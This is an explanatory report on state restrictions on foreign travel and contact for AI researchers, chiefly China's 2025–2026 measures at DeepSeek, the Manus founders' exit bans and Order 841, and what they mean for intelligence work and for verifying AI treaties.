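# State restrictions on overseas travel and foreign contact for AI researchers

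## What travel and contact controls are, and why outsiders watch scientists

Travel and contact controls are rules that limit where people with sensitive knowledge may travel abroad and which foreigners they may meet. A government can impose them directly or leave that to employers. Weapons scientists, officials and others who hold state secrets have faced such rules for generations, in democracies as well as dictatorships. According to a Bloomberg report published in ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), China applied them for years to prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, and has now extended them to people at private AI companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

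Foreign intelligence services are interested in scientists because the people who build a weapon or train a large AI model know things that a satellite photograph cannot show, such as what the work is for and how well it is going. Treaty inspectors seek them out for the same reason. How well either succeeds depends on talent visibility, meaning how much an outsider can learn about who a country's experts are, where they work and what they work on.

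### The ladder of controls

The mildest control is advice. An official, or a manager passing on an official's word, tells a researcher to avoid certain countries, but the researcher can still board the plane. Timsina (2025), in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese authorities were discouraging AI executives from visiting the United States and its allies unless the trip was absolutely necessary. There was no formal ban, and the warnings came from officials in the technology hubs of Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. Such advice may be more binding in practice, since the founder of one major AI startup reportedly cancelled a planned US trip after instructions from Beijing.

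A person who must report trips can still decide whether to go. The employer or a government office collects the itinerary and can punish a person who hides one. Bloomberg's sources said some engineers at private Chinese AI firms had to report trips for some time before they had to seek permission. Contact reporting is a similar duty to tell an employer or authority about meetings with foreigners, before or after they happen. The United States imposes both duties on people with access to classified information or in sensitive government posts. *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the rules. These people must report any continuing tie with a foreign national that involves affection, personal obligation or the exchange of personal information, whether they met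 in person or online.

Debriefing requires travellers to talk to officials when they return. The Journal reported that the Chinese executives who did travel in 2025 had to tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met. Travellers remain free to go and to talk, but a researcher who expects to have to name everyone at a dinner may well decide not to attend, so debriefing probably starts to deter contact before the trip begins.

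Under a prior-approval rule, a person may travel only after an authority or employer agrees. Americans with security clearances need approval even for private holidays. They submit an itinerary, wait for consent, and report any deviation from the plan within five business days of returning. In China, Article 46 of the State Secrets Law requires this approval for people with access to classified information. According to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), the restriction can continue after the person changes jobs or retires. The agency or employer normally enforces the rule by disciplining the person or withdrawing their access. A researcher who gets approval can travel on its terms.

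Under passport custody, an employer or state body holds a person's passport and releases it for trips it approves. Chinese state-owned enterprises do this with senior executives and Communist Party officials, and in 2025 reports described the same practice at DeepSeek, a private company. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, treat an employer's custody of documents as an internal administrative matter, separate from any formal restriction on leaving the country. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* calls the passport requirement an exit ban in practice, applied informally and without judicial review. Both descriptions fit, because Article 12 of the National People's Congress' *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) bars anyone without valid travel documents from leaving. Border officers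 will therefore turn back a researcher whose employer is holding the passport, even though no authority has issued an order against that person. A government can also prevent travel by refusing to issue a passport. Human Rights Watch (2025) found Chinese authorities doing this to applicants from places they associate with online fraud or unlawful emigration, and noted that they have long restricted passports in areas where mostly Tibetans and Uyghurs live.

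An exit ban is an official order, enforced at the border, that stops a named person from leaving. Article 12 allows one for suspects in criminal cases, for parties to unsettled civil cases if a court orders it, and for people who, in the judgment of departments under the State Council, China's cabinet, "may endanger national security or interests". New border rules in September 2026 added certain export control violations to these grounds. Song and Guan point out that an employer's approval does not protect a traveller from a ban. On paper, a ban gives its target more procedural protection than passport custody does, because the 2026 rules require written notice of the facts, the grounds and the available remedies. The rules make an exception for matters of national security or criminal investigation, which could cover many cases involving scientists. A person under a ban can still work,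 publish, speak to foreigners by video and meet them when they visit.

The strictest control is residence in a closed site, where the state houses researchers in a guarded town or compound that strangers cannot enter and residents cannot freely leave. The Soviet Union put nuclear weapon designers in closed towns such as Arzamas-16, now Sarov. The United States ran wartime Los Alamos similarly, and censors there read the mail. Scientists in such places can do research and talk to one another, but they need permission for most other things. Bloomberg's sources described nothing of this kind for Chinese AI staff in 2026.

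States often combine these measures. A scientist may have to get approval for a trip, collect their passport from their employer the day before, and attend a debriefing afterwards.

### How outsiders learn about a scientist

Much of the information is freely available in open sources, which are materials anyone may lawfully read, such as papers, author lists, job profiles, patents and conference programs. An analyst can usually take a name from an author list and find that person's degree, former supervisor and past employers. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University used the names on DeepSeek's papers to trace the education, careers and international moves of more than 200 researchers. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, reported that more than half had never left China for schooling or work.

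An outsider can learn from conference attendance which subjects a researcher follows and who they know. The host government also holds visa and travel records. It learns a visitor's employer, purpose and dates from the visa application, and can question the visitor on arrival. ODNI warns American officials to expect such questioning from foreign services at airports.

Intelligence services use private conversation to gather human intelligence, meaning information obtained from people. ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* states that overt collectors, such as military attachés and officers who debrief willing travellers, do most of this collection. People may not know they are acting as sources, and ODNI's briefing gives the example of meeting someone who shares your interests at a professional conference. China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, describes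 much the same approach in TechRadar's *China's tech secrets are being stolen by foreign spy agencies*. A Chinese employee abroad is offered friendship and help, followed by dinners and longer talks. Two rival governments give their own people nearly the same warning, which is decent evidence that the method is common.

A foreign intelligence service may recruit a scientist to stay in the job and keep reporting, or persuade one to defect and tell what he or she knows. Foreign travel helps with both because it puts the scientist within reach. ProPublica reported that the CIA spent millions of dollars staging scientific conferences to draw Iranian nuclear scientists out of Iran to places where its officers could approach them alone and press them to defect. A first approach can also happen without travel. Zheng's *Foreign spies are recruiting Chinese by phone, social media, security ministry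 warns* reports a ministry warning that foreign agents pose as job recruiters on Chinese phone numbers and social media accounts.

The remaining channel is formal interviews, in which inspectors question scientists under a treaty or other agreement that the state has accepted. In a private interview, no official of the inspected state is present.

Taken one at a time, and supposing that researchers obey them, the controls affect these channels roughly as follows.

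| Control | Papers, author lists, job profiles | Conferences abroad | Visa and travel records | Private conversation | Recruitment or defection | Interviews by inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice not to travel | Open | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Open at home |
| Duty to report trips | Open | Open | Open | Open, unless contacts are reportable too | Slightly narrowed | Open |
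| Debriefing on return | Open | Open | Open | Narrowed | Narrowed | Open |
| Prior approval | Open | Approved trips only | Approved trips only | Narrowed | Narrowed | Open at home; abroad by consent |
| Passport custody | Open | Approved trips only | Approved trips only | Narrowed | Narrowed | Open at home; abroad by consent |
| Exit ban | Open | Closed | No new records | Open at home and online | Defection mostly closed; recruitment narrowed | Open at home only |
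| Closed site | Open unless censored | Closed | No new records | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Only if the state admits inspectors |

Travel controls restrict in-person meetings, but under almost all of them outsiders can still read researchers' papers and profiles. Even a researcher under an exit ban can still publish under their own name and join video calls. A state that wants to hide its experts must also censor what they publish.

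### Checking a treaty through people

People-based verification uses staff declarations, interviews, whistleblowers and the monitoring of key experts to check that a state is keeping a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this personnel-based verification and says it relies on the difficulty of getting a large group to collude without a leak. The paper counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. A whistleblower would reveal a violation on purpose, but staff may also reveal one by accident in interviews, because people who have agreed on a false story still have to tell it convincingly, one after another. The paper also counts national intelligence work as a form of verification.

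All of this requires inspectors to know who the experts are. An inspector with no independent list can question only the people the state puts forward, and a state running a covert program, one it conceals from other states or a treaty body, will put forward people who know nothing about it. A list compiled from open sources lets the inspector ask for someone by name, or ask why a leading specialist appears on no declaration. Inspectors also need access to the people on the list. A scientist who answers with an official in the room has good reason to be careful, which is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes interviews in neutral locations with guarantees of privacy and safety. If the neutral location is abroad, an exit ban blocks the interview unless the state lifts it.

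Baker and colleagues concede that the method is weaker when a violator confines the forbidden work to a few well-vetted people and keeps them under surveillance, because the size of the wider workforce then matters much less. Inspectors also rely on spies. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. A control that a state aims at foreign spies can therefore also deprive inspectors of leads, even if its text doesn't mention inspectors.

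### Why states impose the controls

The most commonly cited motive is fear of leaks. The Journal's sources said Chinese authorities worried that AI experts would reveal confidential information about the country's progress while abroad, and Bloomberg's sources described preventing technology leaks as a key policy goal in 2026. Trivium, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, saw the September 2026 border rules as a sign of how serious China is about stopping the transfer of key technology and technical knowledge, according to a note quoted in ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The evidence for the AI measures is mostly anonymous but consistent from year to year. China's industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment.

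There is less evidence that the restrictions are meant to prevent poaching, the hiring away of talent by foreign firms. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* lists poaching among the worries behind the 2025 advice, beside data leaks and technology theft, but Timsina's summary of the Journal's report does not mention it. Preventing poaching would still be a natural motive, though the restrictions might backfire because, as Bloomberg's reporters observed, engineers with global ambitions may decide to leave earlier in their careers, before the restrictions apply to them.

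Another worry is that the host government will detain a traveller, even one who has said nothing. The Journal reported that Chinese officials feared the United States might detain an executive and use that person as a bargaining chip in negotiations. It compared this to the case of the Huawei executive whom Canada detained at Washington's request during the first Trump administration.

A related concern is scientists' personal safety, which the Ministry of State Security has raised publicly. *State security authorities disclose Chinese scholar coerced into espionage* (2024), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, retells the ministry's account of a scientist surnamed Li. Foreign agents met Li during a research trip on the pretext of checking his entry documents. They took him to a secluded place, searched him and threatened him with life imprisonment until he signed an agreement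 to cooperate, then told him to keep supplying information after he went home. Li reported the matter to the Chinese authorities when he returned, and they cleared him of liability. The ministry named neither the country nor Li's field, and it has an interest in frightening travellers, so the story is better evidence of what the ministry wants scientists to believe than of how often such coercion happens.

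Worry about detention explains advice against visiting the United States and its allies, but it is a much weaker explanation for a rule requiring approval for every trip abroad. Worry about leaks and poaching explains that rule better, because both can happen anywhere.

None of the officials or anonymous sources behind these reports said the restrictions were meant to hide the workforce, but they can have that effect whatever the government intended. A researcher kept at home to prevent leaks applies for no visas, appears on fewer foreign conference programs and meets fewer foreign colleagues who could later say what he or she works on. Intent still matters to how another state should interpret the restrictions, because a government protecting trade secrets may be willing to make an exception for treaty inspectors, while one protecting a covert program will not. Outsiders may be unable to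 tell the two apart for a long time, at least until someone asks for an exception.

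## China in 2025: advice against US travel and passports held at DeepSeek

Most of what outsiders know about China's 2025 measures comes from two news reports. On 28 February the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were advising AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. On 14 March The Information, an American technology news site, reported that DeepSeek had restricted overseas travel for some of its research staff.

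DeepSeek had become famous only weeks earlier. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering), and claimed its models rivalled the best American ones at much lower cost. In February President Xi Jinping held what Timsina called a rare meeting with technology leaders and urged them to "show their talent". Nover (2025) noted in GZERO Media that Xi also asked for a "sense of national duty" in developing technology.

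### The advice to avoid the United States

The Journal's unnamed sources said the advice went to top AI entrepreneurs and researchers, and to executives in robotics and other industries that the state considers sensitive. The Asia Business Daily reported in *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* that it came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the eastern province where Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters. Outlets that repeated the Journal's report mention no written notice, list of names or penalty for going, and they agree that the authorities did not ban travel to the US.

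Summaries of the same article disagree on how firm the advice was. Timsina, writing for Reuters, first described authorities "instructing" people to avoid the United States, but a few lines later wrote that executives were being "discouraged" from going. The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* described the authorities as "advising". Because these summaries share a source, the different verbs are no evidence that the rules differed from place to place. The difference may not have mattered much to a founder who needed local officials' goodwill for permits and funding.

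The informants said the authorities had several fears. Timsina relayed two of them, that experts would leak information about China's progress and that an executive could be detained abroad, as Huawei's Meng Wanzhou was in Canada in 2018. The Decoder added two more, that American companies would obtain technology through acquisitions or licensing and that skilled people would move abroad for good. When The Decoder summarised the Journal's report again later in March, it repeated the worry about acquisitions but not the one about emigration, which is therefore the least well attested of the four. No official has stated any of these fears on the record in the coverage.

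Executives who travelled had to report their plans beforehand and attend a debriefing when they returned. If they answered truthfully, the authorities would build up a record of the foreign contacts of China's best-known AI founders.

The Journal gave two examples of trips that did not happen. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, declined an invitation to the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Another startup's founder cancelled a US trip in 2024. This is much better evidence of official pressure, because the informants attributed the cancellation to instructions from Beijing. The Asia Business Daily also attributes Liang's refusal to the advice, but Timsina and The Decoder report only that he declined. The advice would have covered his trip, because France is an American ally. But Liang's company had become world-famous a few weeks before, and he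 may simply have been busy.

The cancelled trip also shows that officials were intervening in travel before R1 came out. The public learned of the practice in February 2025, but it probably began earlier.

The evidence for the advice is fairly good, though it all comes from anonymous sources. Neither the White House nor China's State Council Information Office, the cabinet's press office, immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment. Reuters, GZERO Media, The Decoder and The Asia Business Daily all relied on the Journal and had no sources of their own, so their reports don't corroborate the story. In May 2026, Bloomberg's own sources backed up the requirement to report trips, but the text in ThePrint shows that Bloomberg cited the Journal for the advice against visiting the United States. It is reasonable to accept that officials gave the advice, but nobody outside China knows how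 many people received it.

### The passports at DeepSeek

Three people familiar with DeepSeek told Qianer Liu and Juro Osawa, for The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, that in the preceding weeks its executives had forbidden some of the employees who research and develop its models from travelling abroad freely. Two other people said that the Zhejiang provincial government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders in person.

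High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, held the passports of some employees, including people in research and development, according to the Indian news site Firstpost, which was relaying a report by The Information. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, added that the fund did this to ensure they could not leave the country without approval. This passport custody worked as a prior-approval rule for travel to any foreign country. It went further than the advice the Journal described, which concerned the United States and its allies and left the decision to the traveller.

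The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says it was unclear exactly how many people were under restriction. It puts the headcount at about 130 for DeepSeek and 200 for High-Flyer, which sets only an upper limit. The other accounts mention "some" or "key" employees, which could mean a dozen people or most of the technical staff.

The reported reason was to prevent the disclosure of "confidential information that could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets". Firstpost attributes these words to Kylie Robison, a reporter at The Verge, but ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees* attributes nearly the same words to The Information. A company can protect trade secrets with its own rules, but under the State Secrets Law, employees with access to state secrets would need official approval to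 travel. The phrase "could constitute" suggests that nobody had formally classified DeepSeek's work, and none of the accounts mentions a formal classification.

DeepSeek gives its models away, but its engineers know a good deal that a published model and paper leave out, such as which experiments failed, how the team obtained and used its chips, and what it plans to build next. A competitor would like to know these things, and the engineers could reveal them in conversation. The Decoder remarked on the contrast between giving away the models and guarding the staff so closely.

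### Who gave the order

The Information's sources said that company executives imposed the restriction, but many later articles blamed the government. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, put "Chinese Authorities" in its headline and wrote that High-Flyer had been "compelled" to store the passports. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first says that the Chinese government confiscated the passports, then two paragraphs later says that High-Flyer did. The newspaper relied on TechCrunch, a technology site, which relied on The Information. Neither the Asia Business Daily nor ForkLog cites anyone who had seen an official order.

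Other details were exaggerated in the same way. The Information wrote that DeepSeek's sudden success had earned it a status "akin to national treasure", but Firstpost and NDTV reported that Xi's administration had given the company that label. NDTV also presented Zhejiang's screening of investors before meetings as a direct role for the Chinese government in deciding who could invest. The many headlines about a state order do not confirm that there was one, because all the outlets were repeating a single report that did not describe one.

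There are still reasons to suspect that officials were involved. The restriction came within weeks of the Journal's report that officials in the same province were advising AI executives against travel, and the provincial government was already controlling who could meet DeepSeek's leaders. Holding passports is also an established practice at Chinese state-owned enterprises, so the executives had a model to copy. But a hedge fund with a suddenly valuable AI company also has commercial reasons to keep its engineers away from rivals, and could have acted on them without official prompting.

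The Decoder concluded that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had decided on the restriction, and the published evidence still does not settle the question. Most likely, DeepSeek's executives gave the order knowing what officials wanted, perhaps after a conversation that neither side would want to put in writing. In 2026, The Next Web similarly described the line between corporate policy and government guidance as blurred in practice. The distinction matters to the engineers because someone who resigns from a company can at least ask for the passport back, while a state restriction can still apply in the next job.

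The secondhand reports in The Decoder, ForkLog and The Asia Business Daily include no statement or denial from DeepSeek, High-Flyer or any government office. DeepSeek did not respond when Bloomberg asked it about travel restrictions in May 2026. Its silence is weak evidence either way, because a Chinese company would have little to gain from discussing such a measure with foreign reporters.

The passport story is less well supported than the travel advice because it comes from a single outlet, and no other outlet appears to have confirmed it independently. The original reporters did have three sources for the travel restriction. The Next Web wrote in May 2026 that top researchers at other private firms were also surrendering passports, citing Bloomberg. But Bloomberg's article, as carried by ThePrint, describes a requirement for official approval and mentions passports only at state-owned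 enterprises. The Next Web may have combined the 2025 story with the 2026 one.

The same article, published by The Next Web in May 2026, misdates the DeepSeek measure. It says the measure began "earlier this year" but links the first surrendered passports to the weeks after R1's release in January 2025. Other later accounts give December 2025. The restriction was in place by March 2025, when The Information reported that it was a few weeks old. The wrong date makes it look like part of the approval requirement that Bloomberg reported in May 2026. DeepSeek's staff were under restriction more than a year before Bloomberg's report, when the government was reportedly still giving other companies advice.

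### What changed for foreign observers

Analysts working from open sources lost very little in 2025, because DeepSeek continued to publish papers with long author lists. The career study by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, and Stanford HAI drew more than 200 names from five papers, well above the roughly 130 employees that The Decoder reported. Former staff, interns and people on High-Flyer's payroll could account for the difference. Outsiders could not tell from the author lists whose passports High-Flyer was holding.

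The loss was in informal conversation. Over dinner at a conference, a foreign colleague might learn who had the important idea in a paper or who was about to leave, which an author list rarely shows. If DeepSeek kept its main engineers at home, those conversations became rarer. Executives at other companies could still travel, but they knew that officials would ask them afterwards whom they had met, and some of their foreign contacts probably guessed this.

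Zhejiang's screening of investors restricted a source of information unrelated to foreign travel. Before investing in a company, investors usually ask about its staff, costs and plans and talk at length with its leaders. Provincial officials could now turn away a fund with foreign partners before the first meeting. The two people who described the screening to The Information did not say how many investors the officials had refused, so its effect is hard to judge.

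It also became harder to tell why a Chinese researcher was absent from a foreign event. Before the Journal's report, a foreign organiser whose Chinese guest declined an invitation would probably have assumed the guest was busy or had a visa problem. Afterwards the organiser also had to consider that officials might have advised against the trip or that the employer might be holding the guest's passport, and the guest might not be free to explain. An intelligence analyst has the same difficulty when a researcher stops appearing at foreign conferences, because the researcher may have moved to secret work or may only have lost permission to travel.

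The measures did not stop people in China's AI industry from talking to foreigners. Five people talked to an American news site about DeepSeek while the company was tightening its controls, and others told the Journal about the government's advice. These sources may not have been employees, and they disclosed company policy rather than technical knowledge. Still, reporters found them without relying on US conferences, and an intelligence service could presumably do the same.

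Foreigners could also still travel to China. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said participants from around the world remained welcome at an AI summit the country was planning for the summer of 2025, according to The Decoder. A foreign researcher could hope to meet Chinese colleagues there, but China's security services could watch the meeting far more easily than they could in Paris.

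## China in 2026: approval lists, exit bans and new border rules

In 2026 Chinese authorities went beyond giving advice on foreign travel and began restricting it. In March they reportedly barred two startup founders from leaving the country, and by May they were requiring selected people at private AI companies to get approval for foreign trips. New border rules followed in the summer. By late September the approval requirement also covered some of those people's families.

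### The Manus founders

Manus is a startup that makes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. It began in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta acquired it for $2 billion in 2025. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that China had barred Manus's co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned them to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign direct investment rules and then told them they could not leave.

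Both founders were based in Singapore, but moving the company there did not protect them once they had returned to China for the meeting. Other founders in their position may have concluded that it is safer to stay away when Beijing summons them. If so, the exit ban will have made the next summons harder to enforce.

The accounts of the case don't give a legal ground for the bans. The planning commission is a department under the State Council, so it could have used the national security clause in Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law. A criminal investigation could have been another legal ground, but the reported questions were about investment rules.

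In April the government moved against the purchase itself. The Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, wrote that China had blocked Meta from acquiring Manus, though "blocked" is slightly misleading because Meta had made the acquisition the year before. Bloomberg describes a demand that Meta unwind the deal. In May, Bloomberg wrote that the founders' exit bans came while the authorities investigated the acquisition. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), published by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reported that Meta had started separating the two companies' operations and data systems by late September. Neither the May Bloomberg article nor the Newtalk article mentions whether Xiao and Ji have since left China.

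### The approval list

On 26 May Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun requiring some people doing advanced AI work to get approval before travelling overseas. According to its anonymous sources, the people told of the requirement so far were startup founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Previously, some private-sector engineers only had to report their trips.

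Officials also chose people in a new way. A state-owned enterprise can hold the passports of everyone above a certain rank, and its staff know whom the rule covers. For the AI list, the authorities assess how critical each person is to the country, not only their seniority or employer, according to the Bloomberg text in ThePrint. A young researcher with a rare skill could therefore be on the list while the head of the department is not. Researchers cannot tell from a contract or job title whether they need permission. They find out when an agency tells them, and their foreign colleagues may never find out.

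Bloomberg's sources said the list was not necessarily linked to the Manus affair, which had come to a head only weeks earlier, and 黃 wrote in September that there was still no evidence that the affair had caused the restrictions. The order of events partly supports them. DeepSeek's owner was already holding passports in early 2025, before Meta bought Manus, so the worry about losing engineers predates that sale. The affair may still have persuaded officials to act faster or more widely.

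It is unclear when the approval rule began. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) and 헤럴드경제's *기술유출 막겠다고 이 정도까지?* (2026), a Ukrainian and a Korean account of a later Bloomberg article, both date it to the beginning of 2026. Bloomberg's May report describes agencies as having begun to apply the rule but gives no start date. Perhaps "earlier this year" became "since the start of the year" in translation. The rule was in use by late May, but any more exact date is a guess.

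### Article 4 of Order 841

The State Council published its new border regulation, Order 841, on 31 July 2026, and it came into force on 15 September. The official notice, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), says that Premier Li Qiang had signed the order. *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (Mok, 2026) gives the promulgation date as 22 July, which is presumably when Li signed it.

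Most of the order's 19 articles have little to do with scientists. At a press briefing, officials from the justice and public security ministries and the immigration administration said the order mainly filled gaps in three areas: the safety of Chinese citizens abroad, the entry of foreigners, and the regulation of firms that handle visa and passport applications (Song and Guan). The provision that matters most to AI researchers is the last part of Article 4, which sets out three grounds for an exit ban (State Council, 2026).

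| What the person has done | Who decides | How long the ban lasts | When the period starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served administrative detention for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years | When the penalty is complete |
| Engaged in unlawful or criminal activities abroad that endanger national security and interests | A competent State Council department, or the government of the person's home province after a diplomatic mission or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years | On return to China |
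| Violated export control, technology trade or other regulations in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security | Competent State Council departments, including the commerce ministry | No limit given | No date given |

The first ground will rarely apply to a researcher, because it covers only people punished with detention for a border offence. Even then, a ban is not automatic, because the immigration authorities must consider the circumstances of the violation and the need to prevent further offences.

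The second ground could more easily apply to a scientist after a conference or a stay at a foreign laboratory. It covers "unlawful or criminal" activity, so it does not seem to require a criminal conviction. A provincial government can also make the decision. For staff who live near the headquarters of Alibaba or DeepSeek, that would be Zhejiang's, whose officials were among those advising AI executives against US travel in 2025.

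蔡 (2026), a political scientist at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, fears in *強化國境安全* that officials could use this ground against a Chinese professor who makes "improper" remarks abroad or discusses advanced technology with foreign colleagues. 蔡 points out that the order does not define endangering national security and interests. The fear goes somewhat too far if the order is read literally, since the activity must be both unlawful and harmful, and an embarrassing remark is not necessarily either. But the body that seeks the ban also judges whether the conduct meets the test, and a researcher who has just come home is in a weak position to challenge its decision.

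The third ground, written for technology, is looser than the other two. It covers conduct that "may endanger" industrial or technological security, whereas the second ground requires activities that do endanger national security. No court or agency needs to have punished the person first. The ban also has no fixed term, as Zhou (2026) warned multinational companies in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a briefing for the law firm DLA Piper. Article 4 does not require the department to review the ban after a certain time, either.

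The lawyers Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether cloud storage, remote access, portable devices or even spoken words could amount to a transfer of controlled technology abroad. If spoken words can, an engineer could export a controlled method just by explaining it in conversation. Song and Guan tell companies to watch most closely when a core team relocates, when an employee joins a foreign competitor or when a change of control takes technology overseas. They single out AI research staff, among others, for attention.

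They recommend making foreign travel part of export control compliance, with written records and clear limits on what each traveller may discuss. A company that follows this advice will vet its engineers' trips even if none of the engineers is on a government list. The order could therefore indirectly extend the need for employer approval well beyond the people Bloomberg's sources described.

The third ground applies only to people who have broken a rule and also pose a risk to industrial or technological security, so Song and Guan conclude that nobody can lose the right to leave under this provision solely because of an occupation or employer. Some news reports made it sound broader. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a reposted Globe and Mail story, said that people "deemed a risk" to industrial or technological security could face a ban. *China imposes travel curbs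 to protect 'national security'* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in The New Indian Express, used similar words.

Article 3 also lets immigration officers ask people why they are travelling, require documents and electronic data to check the answer, and refuse exit to anyone who gives false information. *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示* (陈, 段 and 解, 2026), a second note from the law firm Han Kun, counts giving false information among the new grounds for preventing departure, while Song and Guan treat it separately from the three grounds in Article 4. Under either reading, a researcher who claims to be going on holiday but is going to a job interview takes a larger risk than before.

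### Notice and the exception to it

Article 6 requires an authority that decides on a ban to notify the immigration authorities promptly and to give the person written notice of the reasons and remedies. The exception to written notice covers "similar matters" as well as national security and criminal investigations, which makes it wider than it appears in the lawyers' summaries.

Article 6 sets no deadline for the written notice, so a traveller could learn of a ban at passport control, from an officer who passes on only what the deciding authority put in its own notice. A ban on the technology ground already rests on a danger to industrial or technological security, so officials could easily argue that explaining it could affect national security too. The engineers most exposed to an indefinite ban may therefore be the least likely to get reasons for it.

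### Beijing's assurance

The order frightened people who had nothing to do with AI. Miles Zheng, a Beijing resident, told the Globe and Mail that he panicked only when posts warning about 15 September filled his social media. In the week before that date, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which monitors online discussion, responded that the measures targeted people involved in illegal cross-border activities and not ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News. Song and Guan similarly wrote that the rules were meant to balance openness and security.

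For most travellers, the assurance is consistent with Article 4, since all three grounds require some kind of wrongdoing. It is of little help to engineers on the approval list, because officials do not treat them as ordinary travellers even though nobody has accused them of illegal activity. The Cyberspace Administration also does not run the border or decide on bans, so its promise does not bind the departments that do.

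Businesses also remained uneasy. Japan's Kyodo news agency, in a report carried in Thai by RYT9 as *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*, said the order was aimed at technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies. Kyodo added that it was unclear how the authorities would enforce it.

蔡 also finds Article 2 vague. It allows officials to try to dissuade citizens from visiting countries where incidents that seriously endanger personal safety are frequent. 蔡 asks whether that could include the United States and parts of Europe, given their record of shootings. It could, and Article 2 would then provide a public legal basis for the kind of advice that AI executives received privately in 2025, although dissuasion is not a ban.

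A weaker objection concerns Article 10, which 蔡 reads as allowing the state to refuse exit for any act that endangers national security or interests. That reading would make the conditions in Article 4 almost pointless. Song and Guan place Article 10 among the rules for intermediary firms and describe it as a ban on helping officials, soldiers and certain others to obtain foreign nationality or documents unlawfully. If they are right, it gives the state no general power over travellers.

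### Spouses and children

On 28 September, thirteen days after Order 841 took effect, Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement now also covered the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies, even for short trips abroad. These executives, who include founders of well-known startups, do work that officials regard as critical to national security. According to InternetUA, two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several people that the rule applied to their families.

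The May report was about AI specialists, so the mention of chip executives suggests that the list had grown to include another industry as well as household members. Officials plan to add more people over time. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), published by Newtalk on 1 October, repeated that more additions were expected and specified that the rule covers holidays, visits to relatives and short business trips.

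Bloomberg did not describe a complete ban on travel by these families, and it was unclear whether the same rule applied to the relatives of everyone on the list. Some retellings left out this uncertainty. 헤럴드경제, for example, wrote that the measure extended to the immediate families of those who already needed approval, implying that it covered all of them.

吳 gives the official purpose of the family rule as preventing key people or their close relatives from becoming a channel for leaks. The same article reports speculation that the government will cite personal safety but wants to keep whole families from fleeing. Preventing flight seems the more convincing motive. Most spouses and children know little about how to train a model, and they could reveal what they do know by telephone. But an executive on an approved trip has a strong reason to come back if their family is still in China. If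 relatives had already settled overseas, the executive would no longer have that reason, and foreign officials could more easily persuade them to stay or share what they know.

China's older restrictions on people in sensitive posts, such as nuclear scientists, could affect their relatives in some cases, according to both 吳 and 헤럴드경제. Extending such restrictions to the household of someone who runs a private company was new.

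### What the lists rest on

Song and Guan write that Order 841 creates no new general regime for approving exits. The timing supports their reading, because Bloomberg reported the approval list in May, before the State Council had published the order. The order cannot be the legal basis for restricting a listed engineer who has broken no rule, let alone the engineer's children, although 吳 presents it as the legal source for the later tightening. The lists must either rest on some other authority or have no legal basis.

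The travel approval rule in the 2024 State Secrets Law is the closest match in form to the one Bloomberg's sources described. It covers people with access to state secrets and can still apply after they leave the job. The authorities must refuse a trip if they believe it would endanger national security or seriously harm national interests.

The law fits the people on the list less well. It applies to people whose posts give them access to state secrets, whereas the AI list reportedly depends on a person's importance to the country, and someone can be extremely valuable without holding any state secret. Officials could classify part of a company's research and then treat the people who do it as holders of secrets. Some listed people may already have that status, for instance through government contracts. But a company that gives its models away and publishes its methods would find it awkward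 to have the same work classified, and no report has mentioned such a step. The law's test of access also doesn't cover a spouse or child who has never seen a secret document.

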